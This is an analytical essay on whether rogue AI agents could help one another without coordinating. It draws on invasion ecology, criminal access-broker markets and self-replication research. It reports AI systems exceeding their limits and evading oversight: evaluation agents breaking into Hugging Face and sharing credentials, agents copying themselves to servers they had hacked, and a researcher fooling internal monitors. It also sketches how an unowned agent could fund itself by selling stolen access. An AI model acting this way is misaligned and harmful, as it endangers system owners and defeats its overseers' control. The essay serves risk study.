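# Whether uncoordinated rogue AI agents could help one another through shared infrastructure

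## Rogue agents, facilitation and the two routes

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that acts as well as producing text. It runs commands, logs in to services, and writes and installs code. Normally somebody directs it and can switch it off. AI safety researchers study what might happen if nobody could, and the scenarios in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) range from a single system to many, and from accident to intent. Many systems could be involved without working as a team. Human criminals who have never met often help one another by selling access and tools, and by leaving behind things that the next intruder can use. Could AI agents outside anyone's control do the same without planning anything together?

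In a hypothetical case, agent A breaks into a server belonging to a small freight company. While an administrator is logged in, A copies the access token for the company's cloud account from the server's memory and saves it in a script. A leaves the script on the disk when it moves on. Three weeks later, agent B, built by a different developer, gets into the same server through another flaw. It finds the script and tries the token, which works. B now has access to a cloud account that it could not have reached alone, although the two agents have never interacted.

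The token is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. A had a foothold on the server, meaning working access that an intruder can return to. If B had taken over that access, and not just the token, that would have been a hand-off, in which one party gains a foothold and passes it to another that uses it. Facilitation covers both cases and means that one agent's activity makes another's easier, whether or not either intends it.

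### What makes an agent rogue

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own and is not under the control of anyone entitled to direct it. Published definitions are often narrower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition would exclude an agent that escapes on a Friday and runs until an engineer kills the process on Monday, even though it had plenty of time to leave a token on a disk. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) reserves "rogue AI" for systems that have escaped human control and pursue their own goals. But an agent's goals hardly matter for facilitation, because one still working on its last assigned task leaves the same things behind.

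The distinction between a rogue agent and a criminal's tool matters more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates self-copying agents that people deploy on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. An agent that a criminal launches and steers is a tool, however illegal its work, because somebody is choosing its targets and paying its bills. It can stop being a tool once it has spread to machines the criminal cannot reach, and the result may be a population that "no one owns".

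In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting AI systems outside human control, reported that nobody had confirmed a real incident. Within weeks, OpenAI's evaluation agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the episode from the agents' transcripts. These agents are a borderline case under the definition of a rogue agent, because OpenAI had launched them but nobody there had sanctioned what they were doing.

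### What the second party needs

In the freight company's case, B pays nothing and asks nobody. If A instead offered the token on a criminal forum and B bought it there, B would end up with the same cloud account, but through market-mediated facilitation, which is help that passes through a sale, a rental or a standing partnership.

That route requires B to have something to pay with and to find a seller willing to deal with an AI agent that has no owner and no reputation, which it may not be able to do. A and B also have to trust each other. B has to believe that the token works and that A has not already sold it to others, and A has to believe that B will pay and is not a police officer.

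Researchers have written more about payment than about any other requirement. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) stresses that today's agents typically run on computing power supplied by a human operator. An agent that loses its operator may therefore lose its budget too. The paper is about agents that avoid this problem by earning money and using it to buy more compute. Cryptocurrency makes such agents easier to imagine. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because people exchange it so readily for goods and services. Tests of whether a model could copy itself unaided include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. A wallet would let B pay, but it wouldn't persuade a wary seller to deal with B.

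The other route is incidental facilitation, in which a later party benefits from what an earlier intruder opened or left behind, without any dealings between them. B needs no money, seller or reputation, but it must find the resource, recognise it and be able to use it, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Finding depends heavily on where the thing is. Few intruders will visit one freight company's server, and fewer will open the right folder before an administrator clears it out. Something left in a store of software packages that thousands of systems download from is much more likely to be found, which is why shared infrastructure matters so much to the question. Recognising is probably the easy part for a language model, since a script that contains a token usually also contains the name of the service the token opens, but B still has to look at the script and work out what it is.

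B may find a resource that A left behind and still be unable to use it. Suppose that A, instead of saving a token, had added its own public key to the server's list of permitted users. Only the holder of the matching private key can log in, so B would learn from the public key that somebody had been there, but nothing more. A saved token might also be useless to B if it has expired, works only from certain addresses, or has been cancelled by its owner.

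How much A helps B also depends on how much of the resource A leaves. A resource is rivalrous if one user's share leaves less for others, as with a compute account that has a spending cap. A copied key is not itself rivalrous, since A and B can both hold it without weakening each other's copy, but the resource it unlocks may be. If A has already spent the month's allowance on the freight company's account, the key B finds still works, but there is no compute left to use. A clumsy break-in by A can even leave B worse off than none at all, because it prompts the owner to reset every password and fix the flaw that B would have used.

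### When two intruders have not helped each other

Suppose the freight company's own programmer had pasted the token into a public code repository, where A found it in March and B found it in April. Both would use the same credential on the same account, and the account's logs would look much the same as in the original story. But A would have done nothing for B. This is common exposure, in which several intruders independently find a resource that its owner left open.

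We can tell them apart by asking what B could have done if A had never existed. In the original story, B would have found no token on the disk, but in the repository story it would have found the token anyway. Logs record only what did happen, so the answer usually depends on details such as who created a file and when. It is even harder to tell when the agents share a model, because they may well look in the same places in the same order, which can make two independent searches look coordinated.

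Common exposure can also turn into help. On 10 July 2026 one of the OpenAI agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and, as Wijk and colleagues report, posted them to a message board that other agents were reading. Any of those agents might have found the credentials alone, but after the post they no longer needed to.

### Degrees of coordination

Coordination means that agents exchange messages or adjust their actions to one another towards a shared end. The cases between no contact and a joint plan differ in ways that affect how much agents can help one another, so "uncoordinated" covers more than one condition.

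With no contact, A and B never come across each other's work, and any similarity in what they do comes from how people built them or from the opportunities available to them. The freight company's script involves more contact, because B finds a trace that A left with no reader in mind. Suppose A had instead given the script a name likely to make another agent open it, and added a line explaining which accounts the token unlocks. A still could not tell who would read it, or whether anyone would, but the trace would now be a signal, making the resource much easier for B to find and recognise. With a shared plan, A and B go further, dividing the work and reporting to each other.

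The plan counts as coordination, the litter does not, and the signal is a borderline case because it is only half of an exchange. It becomes coordination once B answers or starts to act for A's purposes as well as its own. Agents can also move quickly from one degree to the next. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but some noticed one another's downloads in a shared package store, one of them set up the message board, and within days hundreds were working together.

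Agents with no common plan could in principle use either the market route or the incidental one. A buyer and seller exchange messages about price and delivery, but they don't need a shared goal. A thief who lists a stolen password may not know who will buy it or why, and criminals who specialise in breaking into networks sell access to strangers in the same way. The routes differ in what B needs. To use a market, B needs money and the seller's trust, while the incidental route takes luck and the skill to find something usable.

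### The ecological source of the idea

Ecologists use "facilitation" for help between species. In 1999 Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle applied the idea to introduced species, those that people carry outside their native range. They coined the term "invasional meltdown" for a process in which such species "facilitate one another's invasion in various ways", so that invaders accumulate faster and faster. The older theory of biotic resistance predicts instead that a community becomes harder to enter as it fills up. Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting invasional meltdown* (Ricciardi and Simberloff, 2025) reports that a 2012 comparison of six prominent hypotheses about invasions found meltdown the most generally supported, but that its empirical support soon became controversial. Two analyses that pooled observations of invaders' effects on one another found help less common than harm.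 *Interactions among multiple invasive animals* (Jackson, 2015) collected 179 observations of one invasive animal's effect on another and found no effect in 46% of them, harm in 39% and help in 16%. For plants, *Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 4,415 observations from 122 experiments. About 70% showed no effect, 18% competition and 12% facilitation, and on average an invader performed 18% worse alongside other invaders than without them. However, most of the plant data comes from glasshouse trials with only two species, and the balance shifted towards facilitation as the number of invaders rose.

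Ecologists also face the common-exposure problem. Invasive plants often found together may be helping one another, but *Facilitation and Competition among Invasive Plants* lists two other explanations: the same conditions suit them all, or they arrived by the same route, for instance in ships' ballast water. Jackson thinks shared routes and repeated introductions account for the most heavily invaded ecosystems. When researchers compared natural sites where an invader grew alone with sites where it grew beside others, 37% of observations pointed to facilitation, against 11% in controlled experiments. There were only 93 field comparisons, and He and colleagues did not design their study to explain the gap, but one plausible reason is that several invaders thrive in good soil and so seem to be helping one another. Similarly, rogue agents on the same badly protected server could look cooperative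 when each got in only because the security was weak.

The ecological work also helps distinguish one-off help from a process that feeds itself, although the word "meltdown" has blurred the difference. Simberloff (2015), in *Two's company?*, complained that many writers use the term for any place with a lot of invaders, while others redefine it as a chain reaction like a nuclear accident. His own definition with Von Holle counted even one-way help between two species. *The impacts of biological invasions* distinguishes meltdown from the narrower "secondary invasion", in which only the later arrival depends on the earlier one. B's use of A's token resembles secondary invasion.

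Other cases are self-feeding, and Ricciardi and Simberloff describe Christmas Island as an excellent documented example. Yellow crazy ants lived there in small numbers for decades, until newly introduced scale insects supplied them with honeydew and the ants multiplied into a vast supercolony. The ants killed off the native red land crabs, which had kept down the giant African land snail, and the snail spread. Ricciardi and Simberloff concede that studies often report help between pairs of species but have rarely demonstrated an accelerating build-up.

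Let *r* be the average number of further intrusions that one intrusion makes possible, counting only those that would otherwise have failed. If *r* stays at 0.2, each intrusion eventually leads to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 intrusions, including itself, which is only a minor problem. At 0.5 the total is 2. If *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and growth stops only when targets run out or defenders bring *r* back below 1. For *r* to reach 1, B must not only benefit from A's token but also leave behind, on average, at least as much usable help as it received, in places where C and D will find it before the owners clean up.

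In practice *r* would vary over time. Ricciardi and Simberloff expect real meltdowns to come in bursts, separated by quiet periods when the community resists newcomers until a disturbance sets off another series of invasions. Stolen credentials might produce a similar pattern, with a high *r* for a few days and an *r* near zero after the owners reset their passwords. A single hand-off between two agents, however well documented, cannot show whether *r* is above or below 1. Showing that requires a chain of intrusions, each of which would have failed without the one before.

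## How cybercriminals pass access to one another

Human criminals use both the paid and unpaid routes, but investigators have documented the paid one far better. Initial access brokers specialise in it, breaking into organisations and letting others exploit the access. Many of their customers are ransomware crews, which encrypt victims' files and demand money to unlock them. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for the victims, and its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of that work in 2025.

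### One hand-off, step by step

When Mandiant cannot tie an intruder to a known group, it assigns the intruder a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". In one of its 2025 cases, the broker was UNC1543 and the ransomware crew was UNC2165, which overlaps heavily with Evil Corp, a gang the United States sanctioned in 2019.

UNC1543 uses hacked websites to infect whoever visits them with a small downloader called FAKEUPDATES. Somebody at the victim organisation opened one of these sites, which put the downloader on their computer. About 70 minutes later, UNC1543 used FAKEUPDATES to install VIPERTUNNEL, a program that UNC2165 uses to carry its traffic into a victim's network. Mandiant treats that installation as the hand-off, although UNC2165 did not begin working through the tunnel until roughly 45 minutes later.

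UNC2165 then opened more connections to its own servers, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine. It copied out terabytes of data with ordinary cloud file-syncing tools, destroyed the backups and encrypted the systems with RansomHub, ransomware that another group rented to affiliates for a $5,000 deposit and 10% of any ransom. UNC2165 had once used its own ransomware, and Mandiant thinks it may have switched to renting because that makes UNC2165 harder to identify and helps it get round the sanctions.

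UNC2165 needed prior arrangements to benefit from a computer that someone else had infected. It had a standing relationship with UNC1543, which supplies almost all of its access, and UNC1543 already had a copy of UNC2165's tunnelling program. The case does not show what UNC2165 paid, and investigators often cannot establish the terms of such partnerships.

Brokers without a regular partner build up an inventory of compromised networks and advertise each one by the victim's revenue, industry and country, and by the type of access on offer. Some buyers refuse hospitals, government bodies or critical infrastructure because attacking them is risky. Others prefer a working login to a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder back in. Sometimes a ransomware crew advertises instead, describing the victims it wants and offering the broker a share of the proceeds, typically 20–50%.

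A foothold can lose its value before the broker finds a buyer, because the compromised system's owner may discover it. About 41% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 caseload were discovered within a week.

A broker's customers can also hinder one another. UNC6016 used online advertisements to spread doctored copies of popular software. When a user at one company installed one of them, UNC6016 passed the resulting backdoor to a crew called UNC4696, which stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, a different doctored program gave UNC6016 a new foothold there, which it passed to another crew, UNC6286. UNC4696's attack had put the security team on high alert, and the team shut UNC6286 out within two hours.

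### What the figures count

Mandiant's four main figures on hand-offs measure different things.

| 2025 figure | Earlier figure | What it counts | Out of which cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% in 2024 | Intruder entered through a foothold that a separate group had established | Investigations with an identified way in |
| 30% | 15% in 2024 | The same | Ransomware investigations with a confirmed way in |
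| 9% | 4% in 2022 | One group only gained access and at least one other did the rest | Incidents investigated |
| 22 seconds | Over 8 hours in 2022 | Median time from the first group's earliest activity to the second group's | Incidents with a hand-off |

The 10% and 30% figures cover what Mandiant calls "prior compromise", meaning that a separate group got in first, whether or not anyone paid for the access. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, takes the doubling to 30% as a sign that initial access brokers are playing a larger role. That is probably right for ransomware, because Mandiant reports that the crews it investigated relied on access partnerships, most commonly with groups that distribute malware for others. But the percentage alone doesn't show this, since it would be the same if every crew had found its way in by chance and for free. Ransomware also made up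 only 13% of Mandiant's investigations, so the 30% amounts to about four in every hundred investigations.

The 9% figure is narrower because it counts only cases involving a group that specialises in getting in, but both it and the 10% figure can miss purchases. If a crew buys an employee's password on a forum and logs in with it, Mandiant may class the case under "stolen credentials", a separate category that also accounted for 9% of identified ways in. That category includes passwords that intruders found in exposed databases and code repositories, so it mixes paid help with access that was openly exposed.

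The median hand-off time fell to 22 seconds, but this doesn't measure how quickly criminals sell access. Mandiant counts from the first trace of an attacker, which may be the automatic delivery of malware, to the first trace of the second group, which may be only a program that the broker installed for it. The second group may not use its access until much later. In the FAKEUPDATES case, the hand-off took about 70 minutes, far longer than the median, and UNC2165 took another 45 minutes to begin its own activity.

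All four figures also depend on analysts' judgement that two sets of traces belong to two groups. In one 2025 campaign, intruders tricked employees over the telephone and stole company data, and the victims later received extortion demands. Google's analysts track the theft as UNC6040 and the extortion as UNC6240 because so much time passed between them, but the same people could be behind both. Mandiant acknowledges that the line between a broker and its closest partners can blur, and if the two are one gang, the hand-off is a division of labour within it.

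### Why buyers and sellers distrust each other

Someone who buys access from a stranger has little protection if the seller takes the money and delivers nothing. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio argued that this problem should cripple open criminal markets, in their case chat channels where anyone with a username could trade stolen card numbers, passwords and hacking tools. They built on Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"*, which used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when only the sellers know what they are selling.

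Suppose the quality *q* of the goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*, so every item could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But if buyers cannot see the quality, then at a price *p* only items worth less than *p* to their sellers are for sale, and their average quality is *p*/2. Buyers will therefore pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is below the asking price. At a price of 0.80, buyers would offer 0.60. The sellers with the best goods would then leave, buyers would lower their offer to 0.45, and this would continue until nobody trades.

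Stolen data fits this model even better than used cars do. A seller can forge a screenshot of a bank balance, or sell the same password to ten people, who then race to empty the account. A buyer cannot lock out the others by changing the password, because the bank would email the account's owner. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers that participants posted failed a basic arithmetic check, so they were invalid. Phishing kits, the ready-made fake login pages that criminals trade, often contained hidden code that sent whatever the buyer stole to the kit's author.

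Criminals call a seller who cheats a "ripper", and Herley and Florêncio treat rippers as a tax on every deal. In their example, a stolen card costs $3.50 and yields $35 in fraud if it is genuine. A buyer who insists on doubling his money needs an average return of $7 per card, so he would pay $3.50 even if only one card in five were genuine. At that rate, genuine sellers would collect $700 on 1,000 cards and rippers $2,800. The 80% ripper rate is calculated from the assumed prices and profit margin, not measured. None of the studies they drew on had observed a completed sale.

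### What holds the trade together

Criminal forums have developed substitutes for consumer law. In escrow, a third party both sides accept, often a forum administrator, holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms that the goods work. If they disagree, a moderator may arbitrate by reading their messages and banning whoever is in the wrong. Some sellers and service operators ask for a deposit, as RansomHub did, which discourages time-wasters but protects only the party holding it.

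These arrangements rely on trusted people, who may cheat too. Herley and Florêncio mention a channel whose administrator provided commands for checking whether a stolen card was valid. The commands did not work as advertised, and researchers suspected the administrator was using them to collect other people's cards. An escrow agent can also disappear with the deposits.

Reputation is a partial remedy. In 2009 it was weak, because a seller exposed as a ripper could come back under a new nickname, and rippers could profit by slandering honest sellers. Later markets improved it. Russian Market, a site operating since 2020, sells "logs", bundles of passwords and browser data that malware has copied from infected computers. According to Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025), each seller there has a score that combines the number of items offered with buyers' feedback, and a high enough score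 earns "Diamond" status. A seller who returns under a new name starts again from nothing. Administrators of such markets also regularly expel sellers who break the rules, which is probably why one of Russian Market's biggest sellers had vanished from the site by 2025.

The site offered more than 180,000 logs in the first half of 2025, typically for about $10 each, so open markets can evidently operate at scale when the goods are cheap and buyers can leave ratings. Rapid7 counted listings, though, and Herley and Florêncio had warned against treating goods on offer as goods sold, so the figures don't refute them. They had also argued that open markets mostly carry goods that are easy to steal but hard to turn into money, which fits a $10 log fairly well. Three sellers account for nearly 70% of the site's listings since 2021, perhaps because buyers prefer sellers they know or because those three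 infect the most computers.

A buyer's simplest protection is to return to a seller who has delivered before, which avoids the ripper tax altogether. Herley and Florêncio compare this to the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that firms exist because people stop buying everything on the open market when each purchase is costly or uncertain. They expected the criminal economy to split into two tiers. Established gangs and alliances would make most of the money in private, while newcomers, people with nothing better to sell and rippers would be left on the open channels. A newcomer could move up only by proving to be a profitable partner, which would be hard for somebody with ordinary skills.

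### When the broker installs the partner's malware

Brokers' newer practice closely resembles that upper tier. The short edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes a growing trend of brokers working directly with the groups that use their access instead of selling it on underground markets. The brokers install the partner's preferred backdoor or tunnel during the original infection, which is how a hand-off can take 22 seconds.

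A partnership also changes when the two sides need to trust each other. In a forum sale, the buyer has to judge the seller and the goods each time. In a partnership, they settle the terms before the break-in, and the broker's software can then repeat the hand-off for every new victim without further discussion. The partner can also quickly tell whether the broker is delivering by checking whether its own program has started connecting back from inside new networks.

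Some access groups still use the forums, either to advertise that they will distribute other people's malware or to answer advertisements from groups looking for a distributor. Strangers can therefore still meet there, but they negotiate a continuing service rather than the sale of access to one company's network. UNC5518, which tricked visitors to hacked websites with fake browser updates and later with pop-ups telling them to run a command, appears to have sold distribution in this way. Mandiant found evidence that a group called UNC5774 bought the service to spread its own tools.

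This is still market-mediated facilitation, because the partner pays or shares its profits and the broker has to agree. But an outsider with money may now find it harder to enter the market, since the best access is no longer publicly listed. Fear of cheats is only one possible reason for the shift. Delivering malware directly is also faster, which matters because victims may clean up their systems within days, and it gives police posing as buyers fewer chances to contact brokers.

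### Using another intruder's backdoor without paying

Criminals also take over access that others have gained, without paying or asking. This is particularly easy with web shells, which are scripts that an intruder uploads to a hacked web server and opens in a browser to run commands on that server. Many intruders download ready-made shells, and developers have hidden code in some popular ones that reveals where each copy ends up. The developers can then use servers that other people broke into.

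The hidden code sends its reports to an internet domain, but many of these domains had expired or had never been registered. In *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, covered by Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (January 2025), the security company watchTowr describes how its researchers collected as many web shells as they could, extracted the domains from the code and registered more than 40 of the unclaimed ones for about $20 each. They then set up a server to record whatever arrived.

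More than 4,000 hacked systems made contact. They included the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court, other government sites in China and Bangladesh, and universities in Thailand, China and South Korea. One shell accounted for over 3,900 of the compromised domains. Its hidden code loaded a picture from the lapsed domain, and the browser's request for the picture revealed the hacked site's address. Another shell also sent the password its user had set to keep other people out.

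The domains that the shells' creators used to find new victims had expired, but many of the shells were still in use, since the picture loads only when somebody opens the shell's page. Whoever bought a domain learned about break-ins by people they had never dealt with, for the price of registration and the effort of reading some old code. The study shows how little money and effort it takes to find other people's footholds, but not how often criminals use them. watchTowr only logged the requests, and did not try to log in or run commands on any of the systems. It then passed the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organisation, so that nobody else could buy them.

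There is older evidence that real outsiders try to do this. In *No Honor Among Thieves*, Starov, Dahse and colleagues (2016) began with 1,449 web shells and examined several hundred in detail. About half of those whose code they analysed had a login check, and a third of these checks could be bypassed by someone who knew how. When the researchers ran the shells on decoy servers, about 30% secretly contacted outside addresses. The decoy shells' own web addresses were secret, but over eight weeks the researchers recorded 690 attempts to reach them, apparently by people who had learned of them through this secret contact. These were attempts, not successful takeovers, and one person may have made many of them.

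Other intruders find shells without the hidden code, by using search engines to look for pages that contain a known shell's name. A website designer who had set up three fake shell pages on one site received tens of such visitors a day over six months. Some shell authors are aware of the risk, since 16% of the shells whose code Starov and colleagues analysed tried to hide from search engines.

### Paid and unpaid help in the same figures

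Mandiant's definition of prior compromise would cover both a crew that bought access from a broker and one that took over a stranger's web shell without paying. Investigators cannot always tell whether an earlier intruder was involved at all. In Asia-Pacific cases, Mandiant found a group sending commands to web shells on compromised devices but could not determine whether that group had installed them.

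Common exposure is easier to separate out, at least when the exposure is a flaw in widely used software. Google's analysts tracked at least four groups that probably exploited one flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP released a fix in April 2025, and six more that did so afterwards. These intrusions count as "exploits", so several groups using the same flaw doesn't inflate the prior-compromise figure.

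The figures suggest that paid hand-offs are probably more common in ransomware cases, where Mandiant's investigators saw the partnerships behind many of the hand-offs. They don't show which route was more common in the other cases of prior compromise. The web-shell studies don't settle this either, because they measure opportunities and attempts, and 4,000 exposed footholds can't be compared with 10% of an incident-response company's caseload.

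The 10% figure gives a rough estimate of *r*, the average number of further intrusions that each intrusion leads to. In 100 investigated cases, ten would involve two break-ins, one by the earlier group and one by the later. That makes 110 intrusions, of which ten followed from another, so *r* is about 0.09. Hand-offs that investigators miss would raise the estimate. But *r* counts only intrusions that would otherwise have failed, which would lower it. A crew without a broker might have guessed a password instead, as intruders did in 20% of the ransomware cases. Brokers also infect many computers that no crew ever uses, and their owners are unlikely to call in Mandiant, so those intrusions are mostly missing from the count.

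## Whether an agent without an owner could buy or sell in criminal markets

The trades and partnerships that Mandiant describes were between people. An AI agent that nobody controls would enter the same markets with no bank account or track record, and would have to earn money before spending any. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how this might happen in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024).

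### The 2024 argument

In METR's argument, a model leaves its developer's control when somebody steals or leaks its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or when the developer publishes them. Copies of the model then earn money, some of it through crime, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. They hide well enough to survive attempts to shut them down, and their number grows.

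METR suggested that rogue agents could earn money from business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a boss or a supplier and persuade an employee to transfer money. It estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Buying chips would be harder without a legal identity, but METR thought the agents could get round basic checks with shell companies or buy gaming graphics cards instead. They could spread their machines over many small hidden sites to avoid a shutdown.

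The authors disagreed about whether such a population would reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, chips that AI companies use in data centres. Recent prices suggest that the fraud income could roughly pay for that many. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the rent for two H100s at $5–8 an hour, so 10,000 would cost $25,000–40,000 an hour, or about $220–350 million a year.

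But the 5% share is an assumption, and human fraudsters competing for the same victims can use AI too. Victims also usually pay by bank transfer, so somebody has to own the receiving account. Human gangs recruit people to lend them accounts. An agent would have to do the same, or get past a bank's identity check to open its own.

Evidence since 2024 suggests that it has become easier for an agent to get loose, because anyone can now download a model that can break into a weakly protected server and copy itself there. Earning money has proved harder than the fraud estimate might suggest. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), 80,000 Hours' account of METR's more recent work, describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of its four runs. Selling a stolen password is a much narrower task than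 starting a business, and newer models may do better, but a rogue agent would probably start with far less than $5,000.

### What agents have managed in tests

To trade, an agent must hold money, pass or avoid identity checks, rent servers and keep itself running. The UK government's AI Security Institute published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from them. The tasks include passing the "know-your-customer" checks that financial services use to confirm clients' identities, buying compute from a cloud provider, obtaining a model's weights, and setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it there.

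In the original RepliBench study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts at a task would score about 52%, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. Outside the test, an agent may not get ten attempts, because a bank that spots a forged passport may not let it try again.

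The institute has also tracked success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep them running. So the skills closest to trade developed first, at least in simplified form. But the evaluations tested each task separately, and a real agent would need to complete several in a row. An agent that completed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

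*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported a test of the steps together in May 2026. Researchers gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a web server, find login details stored there, and install a working copy of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both installed an open model because they could not copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of its runs. In a separate demonstration, it started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help.

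The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had a single planted flaw, no defences and a chip able to run the model, and the prompt gave the agent the target's address. The researchers think finding suitable servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread.

An agent that can steal compute has less reason to buy it in criminal markets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around an open model that runs on one graphics chip. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common security weaknesses. After seven days it had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average. When the worm captured a machine with a suitable chip, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine.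 Because the worm ran on stolen compute, each new infection cost the attacker nothing.

The worm's copies helped one another because the researchers designed them to, so the experiment isn't evidence of whether unrelated agents would do the same. Guan and colleagues also gave the worm no way to hide, partly to limit the danger of publishing their work, so an organisation with good monitoring might have noticed the worm long before the seventh day.

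An agent may soon not even need a graphics chip. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices. They report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified tests, and they expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continue. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), which gives some of the details, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The devices had a debugging port open with no password, so the result is an upper bound.

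The researchers also ran a model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed a 300-word message takes about 17 minutes, which is very slow for hacking but fast enough to bargain with a broker on a forum.

Developers' safety policies now give less weight to autonomous replication. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but dropped it from those thresholds in the 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

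### Agents inside AI companies

An agent may also get compute from the company that runs it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and information about how they monitored those models.

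METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It said the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The most likely motive was simply to finish a task, since companies train agents to complete tasks with limited compute, and more compute makes success more likely. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It searched the web, found somebody offering a free AI model and used that instead. The agent didn't need money, trust or negotiation because the stranger had made the offer publicly.

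METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to act as a hostile model. He disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, monitors can read much of a model's reasoning, and they would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes in the same way. 80,000 Hours reports his estimate that a rogue model at Anthropic would be caught within days, or at most weeks. Rein also wrote 16 good strategies and 16 bad ones for getting past the monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

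The companies could leave the exercise at any point without METR announcing it, so outsiders cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact information about themselves, although METR says it disclosed any redactions important to its conclusions. The findings are already dated. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and by July OpenAI's evaluation agents had broken into Hugging Face.

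### Two agents and one broker

To buy or sell in criminal markets, a rogue agent needs a trading partner, but not necessarily a human operator to hold its money and vouch for it. The trading partner doesn't have to control the agent or even know that it is an AI.

Suppose agent A, from the freight company example, sells its foothold on the company's server to a human broker for cryptocurrency. The broker knows A only by a nickname, as forum users usually do, and assumes A is a person. A month later, agent B buys the foothold from the broker. A has helped B through two sales, although neither agent knows the other exists and the broker, the only human involved, directs neither of them. This would be market-mediated facilitation without coordination between the agents.

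A would need something worth selling, an account on a forum and a wallet that it controls. It would not have to sell much to cover its computing costs. Renting the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. At Russian Market's typical price of $10 for a bundle of stolen passwords, A could cover that by selling three to five bundles a day, before the market's commission.

Starting is harder for B because it needs money first. It could offer the broker a share of its proceeds, as ransomware crews do, but brokers have reason to accept such terms mainly from crews that have already made money for them.

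### Where the trade would break

Identity checks would matter less in criminal markets than in dealings with regulated businesses, such as server rental companies and currency exchanges. Criminal forums do not ask for passports, and an agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without proving who it is. RepliBench suggests that agents are getting better at passing the checks that regulated businesses make, but an agent that sells stolen access for cryptocurrency and spends the proceeds on more stolen access would not face them.

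The same is true of cashing out. Human criminals have to turn their takings into ordinary money to pay rent and buy food, and police often catch them when they do. An agent mainly needs compute, so it can skip that step if somebody will sell it compute for cryptocurrency. An agent paid by bank transfer, as in METR's email fraud example, would still have the problem.

Legitimate payment tools are also becoming easier for agents to use. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly available finance tools for AI agents by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. But a person normally has to open the account behind such a tool, so an agent without an owner would need a stolen or forged account.

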